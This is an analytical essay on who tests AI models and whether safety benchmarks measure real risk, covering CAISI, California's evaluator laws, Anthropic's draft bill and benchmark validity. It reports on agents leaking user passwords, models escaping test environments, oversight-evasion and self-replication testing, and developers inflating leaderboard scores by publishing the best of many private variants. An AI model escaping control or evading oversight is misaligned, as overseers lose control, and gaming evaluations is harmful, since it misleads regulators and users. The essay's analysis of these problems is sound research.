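Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Eric Hartford, who develops and releases modified open models, replied that the evaluation of DeepSeek's models was politics presented as science. He said it had found no spyware or hidden back door in the models, although readers might easily think it had.

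Hartford was right about the back door, but a model can be insecure without one. An agent that hands over its user's password is a danger to that user, whatever its developer intended. The gap between 94 and 8 per cent is much too large to be luck. One of the American models, gpt-oss, was open, so CAISI was not simply comparing open models with closed ones.

Other findings depended more on what CAISI chose to compare. It reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but it based this on a single American model, which cost 35 per cent less on average for similar performance. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. A ministry in a third country would also want to know how often the models repeated misleading American narratives, even if they rarely did so, but CAISI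 published no measure of this.

CAISI's measurements look sound, and its government's interests are easiest to see in what CAISI chooses to test. A government can influence which dangers its institute tests for without anyone altering a score.

It would be harder to detect the US centre being lenient with American developers than being harsh on foreign ones. Anyone can download a DeepSeek model and repeat the public tests, but outsiders cannot do that with an unreleased American model. The centre has published only a few of its evaluations. There is no evidence that it has been lenient with American developers, but the public has few ways to check.

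Supporters of public testing can reply that a government's interests are at least known, and that some of them conflict. The administration that wants American AI to dominate also restricted two of Anthropic's models in June. A better reply is that several governments can test the same model, so nobody has to rely on just one.

#### A public benchmarking consortium

Most countries have no leading developer and no large testing institute. A health ministry in Kenya that wants to use an American or Chinese model has to trust the developer, the developer's government, or a benchmark with few if any questions in Swahili. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* argues that benchmarks are the main way public institutions can influence AI they did not build. This argument applies most strongly to countries in Kenya's position.

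In a public benchmarking consortium, governments and perhaps universities would share the work of writing tests, keep some of the questions private and publish results for the models that members want to use. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, to which Kenya belongs, has already tried something close to this. In a joint exercise led by Singapore and published in 2025, its members tested two open models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. They used more than 6,000 translated prompts and had both people and a language model judge the answers. The models' safeguards and the automatic judge were both more reliable in some languages than in others, which a test written only in English would have missed.

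Countries can save money by sharing tests on subjects that are the same everywhere, such as chemistry. A country that can afford 100 questions gets a margin of error of about ten percentage points on a score near 50 per cent. If ten countries each contribute 100 questions and all accept the combined test, the margin falls to about three points. Each country would still have to pay for its own local tests, because the other countries' 900 questions would not help Kenya measure how well an AI system handles Kenyan land law or Swahili medical slang.

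A consortium's influence would come mainly from purchasing. Its members could test any open model without permission, and closed models once they were on sale. But a developer would have little reason to give a group of small customers early access unless the members agreed not to buy models that failed their tests.

Members would also have to agree on what counts as failure, which can take a long time, as it has for Europe's standards bodies. They would probably share less about weapons than about languages, since few governments will give nine others their best test questions on pathogens. A consortium is therefore more promising for testing everyday use than for testing catastrophic misuse, where the case for a national institute with access to secrets is stronger.

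### Licensed private evaluators

Private firms can pay higher salaries than a government laboratory and hire faster. If there are several, one bad evaluator does not decide every case. The state keeps its authority by deciding who may do the work and withdrawing permission from those who do it badly. In 2019, Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a version of this in which governments would set the outcomes they wanted and developers would have to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. Clark later co-founded Anthropic.

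California has gone furthest towards the idea. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which lets the state designate private bodies as independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls SB 813 the first law of its kind in the nation and describes the framework as voluntary. The bill's first draft was also voluntary but offered developers a much bigger reason to take part.

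#### From immunity to evidence

Under the March 2025 draft of California's SB 813, the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models could have used the certificate as a defence against claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, called this an "immunity shield".

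The analysis found weak checks on the certifiers. An applicant would audit its own independence from the industry. The attorney general could revoke its status, for example if a model it had certified caused significant harm, but could not modify its plan for assessing models. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, thought only a handful of bodies, including itself, were likely to qualify. An unusual pair of groups, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, opposed the bill.

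Legislators then weakened the shield in stages. Suppose a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice and an injured patient sues the developer:

- Under the March 2025 draft, the developer could show that the model had a certificate when the injury happened and defeat the claim.
- Under a later version, the court would start by presuming that the developer had taken reasonable care, but the patient could try to prove otherwise.
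- Under the final law, the court may consider that an audit took place, but the audit does not decide the case.

The original shield would have harmed the market for evaluations as well as the patient. Developers would have had a strong reason to look for the certifier most likely to grant a certificate, because a certificate could defeat a lawsuit. Removing the shield made the scheme much safer, but it also removed developers' main reason to hire an evaluator, and the legislature did not require them to hire one.

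#### What an IVO has to do

The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or ending it. California may therefore go more than a year without any IVOs after the law takes effect in January 2027.

An applicant must show that it is competent to assess AI risks and must submit the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use. The state judges whether these are good enough instead of prescribing a test.

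An earlier version of the bill would have given the state a larger role. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes the June version, which would have created a seven-member commission with seats for businesses, an academic, civil society, workers, the accountancy board and the attorney general. The commission would have published two standards for assessing AI systems, one for minimum compliance with state law and one for developers that wanted to do more than the law required, and reviewed both at least once a year.

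The legislature dropped the commission. The agency must now consider existing standards when it writes its criteria, and it must hold working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must consult consumer, labour and civil society groups only "as appropriate". It must publish its criteria and review them regularly, though the law sets no interval.

Evaluators who choose their own methods can replace a benchmark when models outgrow it, without waiting for a commission to vote. But this freedom also lets developers shop around for a lenient evaluator. Suppose two IVOs both use the virology test, but one treats a score of 40 as dangerous while the other uses 50. The agency could reasonably find both competent. A developer whose model scores 46 will prefer the second, and the public may never learn that the first would have judged the model dangerous.

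The conflict-of-interest rules are more specific than anything in the White House accord. An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but the result may not affect whether it is paid or how much. The IVO must not depend on that company for its operations or management, and the company must not control its conclusions. Evidence on auditors in general bears on whether these rules are enough when the client still picks the evaluator.

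When deciding whether to suspend or end an IVO's designation, the agency must consider failures to follow appropriate standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence, and cybersecurity lapses. The law names no body to hear appeals from IVOs that lose their status, though state courts can generally review an agency's decisions. SB 813 also gives developers no way to appeal an IVO's findings to the state.

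Each IVO has to send the agency and the legislature a yearly report that summarises its methods and describes changes in its funding. It can remove trade secrets and security details, but must explain what it removed and why.

Under SB 813, nobody has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or use AI in California. Failing to meet a standard under the law also does not by itself make a company liable.

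#### The register of auditors

AB 1405 is stricter about who may work as an auditor. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register by 1 January 2029, a year after the deadline for IVOs. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit". This is an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law.

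That definition leaves out a lot of testing. A firm that ran the virology test on a model and reported the score would arguably not be auditing internal controls, so it might not need to register. The law also does not require audits. The Assembly committee noted in July 2026 that California had not yet required independent AI audits, although several bills had proposed doing so.

Registered auditors may not assess their own work. They may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the audited company with material responsibility for what is being audited. Individual auditors may not seek or accept work with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the law would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. The final law lets them start the day after they finish, so an auditor who hopes to be hired after the audit has much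 the same reason to be lenient as one negotiating for a job during it.

Each audit report must state its limits, including any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. Members of the public can report misconduct. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, but must first give it written notice and a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem or contest the removal. Licensed accountants can meet many of the requirements by following their profession's existing rules, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

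The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) recorded an estimate that the version of the scheme then under discussion would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. Registration fees are meant to help cover this, but the audit register may not attract many paying members because nobody has to buy the audits.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the two laws were a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits". OpenAI welcomed them but would prefer a federal requirement. Both positions make sense, since a state that wants to require audits in 2029 will need qualified auditors by then. For now, California is deciding who may audit AI developers, but no developer has to be audited.

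#### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach in a draft bill it had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. The bill would require developers to let outside evaluators assess their models and practices, but the evaluators would not need a licence.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department under the bill. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it to the department within 72 hours.

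To block the model, the department would then have to persuade a federal court that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

A test result would rarely be enough to meet that standard. A score of 46 on the virology test suggests that a model could help someone make a weapon, but it does not show that anyone is about to try. The department would also need evidence about people, perhaps from intelligence agencies, and would have to present it in court.

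*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Both would require outside evaluation, but under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point."

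Bullock's prediction is plausible but not inevitable, because some developers will pay for a demanding evaluator whose approval is worth more to customers, investors and insurers. But rules exist mainly for developers that would prefer a lenient evaluator, and unless evaluators need a licence, the government cannot remove lenient ones from the market.

Hashim also objects that the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. This is a serious imbalance that one more sentence could easily fix.

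The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It could therefore displace parts of California's scheme before the state has designated any IVOs.

The proposal is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic had argued four months earlier. The Assembly committee quotes a June essay in which Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and wrote that the government should block or reverse their release if they failed to meet high safety standards. It also quotes a framework that Anthropic published with the essay, under which an independent evaluator would publish a review of the developer's risk report and say whether it disagreed with the main claims.

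The court requirement has a reasonable defence, though the missing licence does not. A company that went through June's export controls will naturally want a judge involved. But the draft gives the public no right to object when a dangerous model stays on sale that is comparable to the developer's strong right to be heard.

Anthropic defended the draft at first. A spokesperson quoted in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) said it included "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". After several days of criticism, the company told lawmakers that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. Hashim also says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

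California and Anthropic have each left out half of what Clark and Hadfield proposed. California will check the evaluators but won't require developers to use them, while Anthropic's draft would require developers to use an evaluator without anyone checking whether it was any good. The gap in Anthropic's draft is probably easier to exploit, because a developer could satisfy the law with a weak evaluation and then advertise that it had complied. Under California's system, a developer that doesn't hire an evaluator at least cannot claim that anyone has approved its model.

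### The arrangements compared

The consortium has no agreed rules yet, so its row shows what its members would have to decide. In the other rows, "nobody named" means the text doesn't assign the job to anyone, though a court might still hear a case under general law.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the test? | Who pays? | Who can withdraw the evaluator's authority? | Who hears appeals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
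| Developers, under the White House accord | The developer; the outside auditor checks the developer's controls | Not stated, presumably the developer | Nobody named; the developer can change its auditor | Nobody named |
| US government testing through CAISSI | CAISSI, sometimes with developers or contractors | Mostly taxpayers | The Commerce Department or Congress, by changing its duties or budget | Nobody named in the voluntary scheme |
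| Public benchmarking consortium | Member governments, jointly | Member governments | The members, if their rules allow it | The members would have to create a body |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | The IVO proposes its methods and the state reviews them | Usually the company that hires the evaluator | The Government Operations Agency | Nobody named for IVOs; a registered auditor can contest its removal with the agency |
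| Anthropic's draft federal bill | The evaluator, with no federal standard | The developer may pay | Nobody, since there is no licence to withdraw | A federal court decides whether to block a model; nobody named for disputes over an evaluation |

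## Do the tests measure the risks that rules are meant to control?

All of these arrangements depend on a model's score being related to the danger the model poses. If it isn't, licensing evaluators and letting companies appeal won't correct the mistaken decisions that result. Researchers call this construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure.

### What benchmark authors set out to measure

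The largest review, *Measuring what Matters* (2025), covers 445 benchmarks for language models. Bean, Kearns and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and narrowed them down with keywords and a language model. Twenty-nine experts then recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, how its authors chose and scored the tasks, and what they concluded.

About 22 per cent of the papers did not define the ability their benchmarks were meant to measure. In the other papers, 48 per cent of the definitions were contested. That leaves about 41 per cent of the benchmarks with a definition that was both stated and widely accepted.

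The reviewers give "harmlessness" as an example of a contested safety term. One team may call a model harmless because it refuses to explain how to pick a lock, while another counts the same refusal as a fault. If a legislature required a harmlessness score of 90, whoever wrote the benchmark would decide which team's view applied.

Only 53 per cent of the papers gave any evidence that the test measured what it was supposed to measure, and fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Sixteen per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

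These figures are approximate because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Alignment benchmarks made up 8 per cent of the sample, so the review is mainly evidence about capability tests. A benchmark that lacks a definition isn't necessarily bad, since a good set of coding problems may measure coding well without one. But a regulator who has to defend a threshold in court will need a written definition.

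### When the margin of error decides the case

The 16 per cent figure matters because the margin of error can decide whether a rule covers a model, as it did in the virology example. Suppose another rule applies to models with accuracy above 60 per cent, and a model answers 310 of 500 questions correctly, or 62 per cent. The standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points, and the 95 per cent interval extends roughly twice that far in each direction, from about 58 to 66 per cent. The test therefore can't show whether the model's true accuracy is above or below the threshold.

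The result is still some evidence that the true accuracy is above 60 per cent. If every level of accuracy had seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds of that would now be better than four to one. Officials can't weigh those odds if they see only the figure of 62 per cent.

The test would need about 2,300 questions to distinguish a score of 62 from one of 60 with 95 per cent confidence. The original 500 would be more than enough for a model that scored 70.

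This calculation treats the questions as a random sample of the kind of question the rule is about. Bean and colleagues found that only 17 per cent of benchmarks used any random sampling and 12 per cent relied entirely on data that was easy to get. More questions of the wrong kind would narrow the interval without moving it closer to the correct value.

### Chance and severity

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks built specifically for safety and compares them with how engineers assess risk in older fields. In those fields, risk is roughly the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity.

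Most of the benchmarks don't measure how severe the harm would be. In 79 per cent of them, the main or only result is the share of responses that pass or fail, so a model that writes 20 insults could get the same score as one that gives 20 people a working recipe for a nerve agent. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they use.

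The benchmarks also give little information about how likely harm is in use, because they measure how often a model fails on test prompts and not how often people make dangerous requests. Suppose two services each have 10 million conversations, and both use a model that fails on 2 per cent of dangerous requests. If 1 in 10,000 conversations on the first service contains such a request, the model will give about 20 harmful answers there. If 1 in 1,000 does on the second, it will give about 200. Yu and colleagues recommend combining benchmark results with estimates of how often people make each kind of request.

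Their review also found that 81 per cent of the benchmarks test only for dangers that their authors had already identified, using triggers fixed in advance. Only two test for wholly unforeseen dangers. This matters less for a law about biological weapons, a known danger, than for a developer who cites a collection of such tests as evidence that a model is safe in general. A more serious problem for both is that 68 per cent of the benchmarks rely on a single message and reply. Agents now work for hours with tools, and a person seeking dangerous help can spread the request over many messages.

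#### Why rare harms need a different kind of test

A clean result is worth much less when the harm is rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far such a result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model refuses all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, and an official wants to know whether its failure rate is *p* or half of *p*. The official should multiply the odds on the worse rate by

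[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]^520

If the official initially considered rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200 equally likely, the probability of the worse rate falls from 50 per cent to about 7 per cent. If the two rates were 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, it falls only to about 44 per cent, so the official has learned very little.

Kaur, who works at a security company's research laboratory, audited eight sets of tests and concluded that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes independent prompts with a fixed failure rate, which doesn't hold for a determined attacker who learns from each attempt.

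### Six benchmarks and the EU's list of dangers

The EU's Code of Practice names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined how much popular benchmarks cover these risks.

The researchers took 22 items from the Code, of which 13 are things a model might be able to do and 9 are ways it might tend to behave. Experts labelled 597 benchmark questions by hand, marking every item that each question tested. The researchers tried three language models on the same questions and chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed best with the experts, to label all 194,955 questions in six benchmarks.

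It found no questions about evading human oversight, about a model copying or improving itself, or about carrying out AI research. It found 17 about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats and 31 about offensive cyber skills. The labelling model classed more than half of the questions as tests of hallucination (stating false things as fact), largely because it put ordinary exam questions in that category.

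The zeros are believable, but most of them result from the choice of benchmarks. The six were MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam, which ask academic questions; BBQ, which tests for social bias; TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions; CommonsenseQA; and Big-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. A commonsense quiz doesn't test whether a model can copy itself to another computer. The researchers left out coding benchmarks, which come closer to testing whether a model can do AI research. They also left out SecureBio's biology tests, although their own survey listed OpenAI and Anthropic as users.

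Prandi and colleagues reply that they wanted to examine the evidence companies commonly publish and that confidential work with groups such as METR is not part of public accountability. That is a good reason to exclude confidential tests, but not tests that already appeared in companies' public documents.

The labelling is least reliable for the rarest dangers. The researchers chose questions for hand-labelling mostly in proportion to each benchmark's size, without regard to the danger. If only 17 questions in 194,955 concern weapons, a sample of 597 will usually contain none. The labelling model's good overall agreement with the experts therefore doesn't show that it would recognise a question about evading oversight. The model also labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a tendency to use abilities harmfully, which is implausible for an academic exam.

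The total is also inflated. The study counts 115,700 questions for MMLU, which matches the full download, but most are practice questions from other datasets. The scored exam has about 14,000 questions.

Public tests for the neglected dangers exist. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sorted 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four risks, including loss of control, and ran 1,188 items from them on 18 models. *Measurement Without Validity* therefore overstates its finding when it applies the zeros to "the entire public benchmark corpus".

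Emmerson and colleagues also gave the models several versions of each request, some reworded and some set in a simulated workplace. Scores were 14 to 37 points lower when the researchers counted a model's worst response to each request instead of the average. Some drop was inevitable, since the worst of several results can't be better than their average. In a blind check, a human rater judged that 17 per cent of the sampled rewrites no longer tested the original harm. But an attacker needs only one bad response, so the worst-case score is more relevant to deliberate misuse.

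### Safety scores that follow general ability

A test can cover the right subject and still measure something else. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues suspected that many safety scores mostly reflected how capable a model was. They gave each of 26 chat models a general-ability score that combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, then compared the models' ranking on ability with their rankings on safety benchmarks.

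Scores on a test of ethical knowledge had a correlation of 0.82 with models' ability, and scores on TruthfulQA had a correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation between ability tests averaged about 0.68. Among other safety tests, more capable models did worse on a test of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear (−0.67), and several bias tests had little connection with ability. Ren and colleagues used "safetywashing" to mean presenting ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety.

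A test with a high correlation can still be useful, because a model that makes fewer mistakes is safer for some jobs. But the correlation is a problem when a rule relies on the test, because a developer could pass by training a larger model, which might be more dangerous if someone wanted to misuse it.

The models in that study are long obsolete, but newer work supports part of the finding. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to rankings on ability tests than to rankings on other tests with the same label. The findings held in separate analyses of models released before and after October 2024.

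Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, and tests of whether they refuse harmless ones, were exceptions because they measured something distinct from ability. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, as one would expect if some models are more cautious than others.

BBQ shows how a bias test can end up measuring reasoning ability instead. Developers often report it as their only bias benchmark. In one example, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests, so a buyer who chose the model with the highest BBQ score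 might get the one that reasons best rather than the least biased one.

#### The effect of the scoring formula

The link between safety scores and general ability can also depend on how researchers score the answers. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied four safety benchmarks for agents, including R-Judge, which asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. R-Judge's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. The correlation between F1 and MMLU scores was 0.76, but the correlation between MMLU scores and the share of harmless records that models correctly cleared was 0.16.

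F1 also rewards a program that labels every record "unsafe". About 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe, so the program catches all of these and 52.7 per cent of its warnings are correct. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1), or 0.69. Five of the 21 real models scored lower.

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* shows how much a benchmark's results can depend on its scoring method. One benchmark's method classed 97 per cent of the responses to its own questions as unsafe, while another's classed only about 12 per cent of the same responses as unsafe. The five benchmarks in the study ranked models fairly consistently on concrete harms such as fraud and adult content, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate, where much depends on context.

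Even a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests may not be a single trait. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) analysed HarmBench, a popular test of refusal, and found that several underlying dimensions predicted models' responses far better than one did. Combining different tests into one safety rating is even riskier. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated the reliability of such a rating, based on four benchmarks, at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The uncertainty interval ran from 0 to 0.88, so the rating could be almost entirely unreliable or highly reliable.

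These results favour narrow rules. Regulators have a reasonable chance of finding tests that agree on whether a model helps with fraud, but a much smaller chance of finding tests that agree on whether it is "safe" or "ethical".

### Whether specialist tests fill the gap

Government institutes, non-profits and developers have specialist evaluations to test whether a model could escape human control. Defenders of testing can reply that nobody decides this from the model's MMLU score.

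This is true of all three subjects on which Prandi and colleagues found no questions. In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests of self-replication. It divides self-replication into steps, such as renting computers and copying a model's files out of a protected system. Models at the time managed many steps but struggled with others, including passing identity checks. METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, compares models with human experts on seven problems in AI research.

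*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on those models, covers tests for "deceptive alignment" (the risk that a model deceives its overseers), along with weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached the company's danger level in any of these areas. In AI research, the model's average result was below the human baseline, but on two problems its best attempt beat the best expert solution. Its cyber abilities had increased enough for Google to plan more frequent testing. A specialist test can therefore give a warning before a model reaches a threshold, though the warning is useful only if the developer chooses to act on it.

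Kaur's arithmetic also supports using expert testers. Suppose an expert could get a harmful answer out of a dangerous model nine times in ten, but out of a safe one only once in ten. If the expert tried once and failed, that result would be as informative as about 4,400 clean results on ordinary prompts are for the earlier question of whether the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 or half that. Kaur chose these success rates for illustration. A real tester would need evidence of how often the method works on both kinds of model. A record of breaking models isn't enough, because a method that breaks every model can't distinguish safe ones from dangerous ones.

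The reply therefore refutes the claim that nobody tests for these dangers. It doesn't show that the specialist tests are valid, and outsiders often can't check. METR published RE-Bench's problems and the experts' results, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the test. But SecureBio keeps the answers to its virology test private, and the US government's benchmark for cyber capabilities is classified. Bean and colleagues could count how many academic benchmarks used proper statistics because they could read the papers, but nobody outside the government can say whether the classified benchmark does better.

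Companies may also be disclosing less in general. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a fall from 58 to 40 in the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on the information they publish. The index's makers changed its criteria between editions, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable.

Secrecy is often justified for questions about weapons, but it leaves the public least able to judge the quality of the tests most relevant to catastrophic risk.

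### Scores and harm after release

The best way to validate a test would be to compare models' scores with the harm those models caused after release. There is little evidence of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, cites one study in which error-prone models scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones. In another, models that did well on medical benchmarks still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

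Both studies are good evidence that a high score does not prove a model is reliable. They are weaker evidence that scores predict nothing, because even a model that did well on an excellent test would give some bad answers in 300,000 interactions. Judging the test would require knowing whether models with higher scores gave fewer bad answers.

Wang and colleagues report a more encouraging result, though not from real use. Models that resisted harmful tasks on AgentHarm, one of their four benchmarks, also tended to resist a separate set of jailbreaks. The correlation was 0.72 after the researchers adjusted for general knowledge. AgentHarm scores therefore predict behavior beyond the benchmark's own tasks, but both tests measure willingness to help with harmful requests, not whether harm such as injury or theft results.

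For common harms, a much better study is feasible. Before release, developers would publish a prediction, for example that a new model will give unsafe medical advice half as often as the old one. An independent team would then grade random samples of real conversations without knowing which model had produced them. If the true rates were 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the team would need about 47,000 conversations from each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A popular chatbot has far more than that in a day. It would be harder to protect users' privacy and to make sure that the grades, most of which would have to come from language models, matched those doctors would give.

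One pair of models would not be enough to validate a test. Wang and colleagues first found an apparent trade-off between two kinds of safety, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but it disappeared when they had 18. Even with about 20 models, their study could reliably detect only correlations of roughly 0.62 or more.

Safeguards would also complicate the comparison. Developers add stronger safeguards to a model that tests as dangerous, so it may do less harm in use than one that passed. Researchers who ignored this could wrongly conclude that the test was worthless, when the model did less harm because developers had acted on the result. They would need to compare models with similar safeguards and similar users.

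Studies of this kind can't validate a test of pandemic risk, because calculating a rate would mean waiting for many pandemics. The evidence has to come from earlier steps toward a pandemic. For example, researchers could check whether a high-scoring model helps novices do better at harmless laboratory work that needs the same skills.

Near misses could also provide evidence. The developers whose models got out of test environments in 2026 could publish those models' earlier scores on tests of hacking and of evading oversight, along with the scores of comparable models that did not get out. If the two groups had similar scores, regulators would have good reason to stop relying on those tests to assess the risk of models getting out.

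## Can the developer or the model influence the score?

A test can measure the right thing and still mislead if the developer, or the model itself, can influence the result. Developers have an incentive to do so because they gain from high scores on tests of useful skills and low scores on tests of dangerous knowledge. They can train a model towards a familiar test, but they can also improve a published score without improving the model at all.

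Most known cases of a developer or model influencing a score broke no written rule. There is little proof that developers have cheated, but plenty of proof that test makers' rules and contracts have let developers publish misleading scores.

### Publishing the best of many attempts

The Arena leaderboard, previously called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, turns users' votes into something like a chess rating. A model rated 20 points above another should win about 53 of every 100 votes between them.

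In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited Arena's leaderboard using records of about 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected 5,800 contests themselves to look for unreleased models running under temporary names. They found that Arena let developers test several unreleased versions at once, see the scores and publish only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 such versions on the main leaderboard in March 2025, just before it released its Llama 4 models. Google had 10 between January and March.

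A developer can gain from testing many versions of a model and publishing only the highest score, even if all the versions are equally good. Each score comes from a limited number of votes, so chance makes it a little too high or too low. These errors average out to zero for a developer that tests one version and publishes the result regardless, but the highest of many scores is usually too high. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the best of two scores is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the true level, the best of 10 about 1.5, and the best of 27 about 2.0.

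In Singh and colleagues' live experiments, the 95 per cent margin of error on a score was typically about 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. With that much noise, the highest score among 27 equally good versions would be about 21 points too high.

In the first experiment, the researchers submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B model without telling Arena they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The second experiment used two different versions of a larger Cohere model that had both done well in the company's own tests. The versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

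With margins that wide, two equally good models will differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time, so the gap between the identical copies doesn't mean that Arena measured badly. Luck is less likely to explain the 38-point gap, so Arena's users probably preferred one version of the larger model.

#### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* pointed out that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, and argued that the paper exaggerated the benefit of private testing. The paper's simulated gains are hard to rely on. In one place it gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another about 50 points from testing 20. The size of the gain depends on how much the researchers assumed scores vary. LMArena's analysis put the gain at about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes.

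Errors of 11 and 21 points are both plausible, because noise shrinks as votes accumulate. The error also shrinks after release as new votes come in. If a score was 21 points too high after 1,000 votes and Arena combined those with 2,000 new votes, the score would be about 7 points too high.

A developer that privately tests 27 different versions can also find the one that Arena's users like best, and that version's higher score will last as new votes come in. LMArena sees nothing wrong with this: "A good benchmark should help people find the best model." That is reasonable if the version people prefer in a short comparison is also the best one to use, which it may not be.

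The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues called the testing policy undisclosed and found no private versions from academic laboratories. LMArena replied that it had published the policy in March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this, and it does not affect the calculation about picking the best of many scores, which is correct.

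Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models had received 20.4 per cent of all Arena contest data and Google's 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7 per cent. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's final training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test based on Arena questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and no human judges. The experiment makes a gain on the real leaderboard likely, but it can't establish the size of that gain.

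#### What Arena changed

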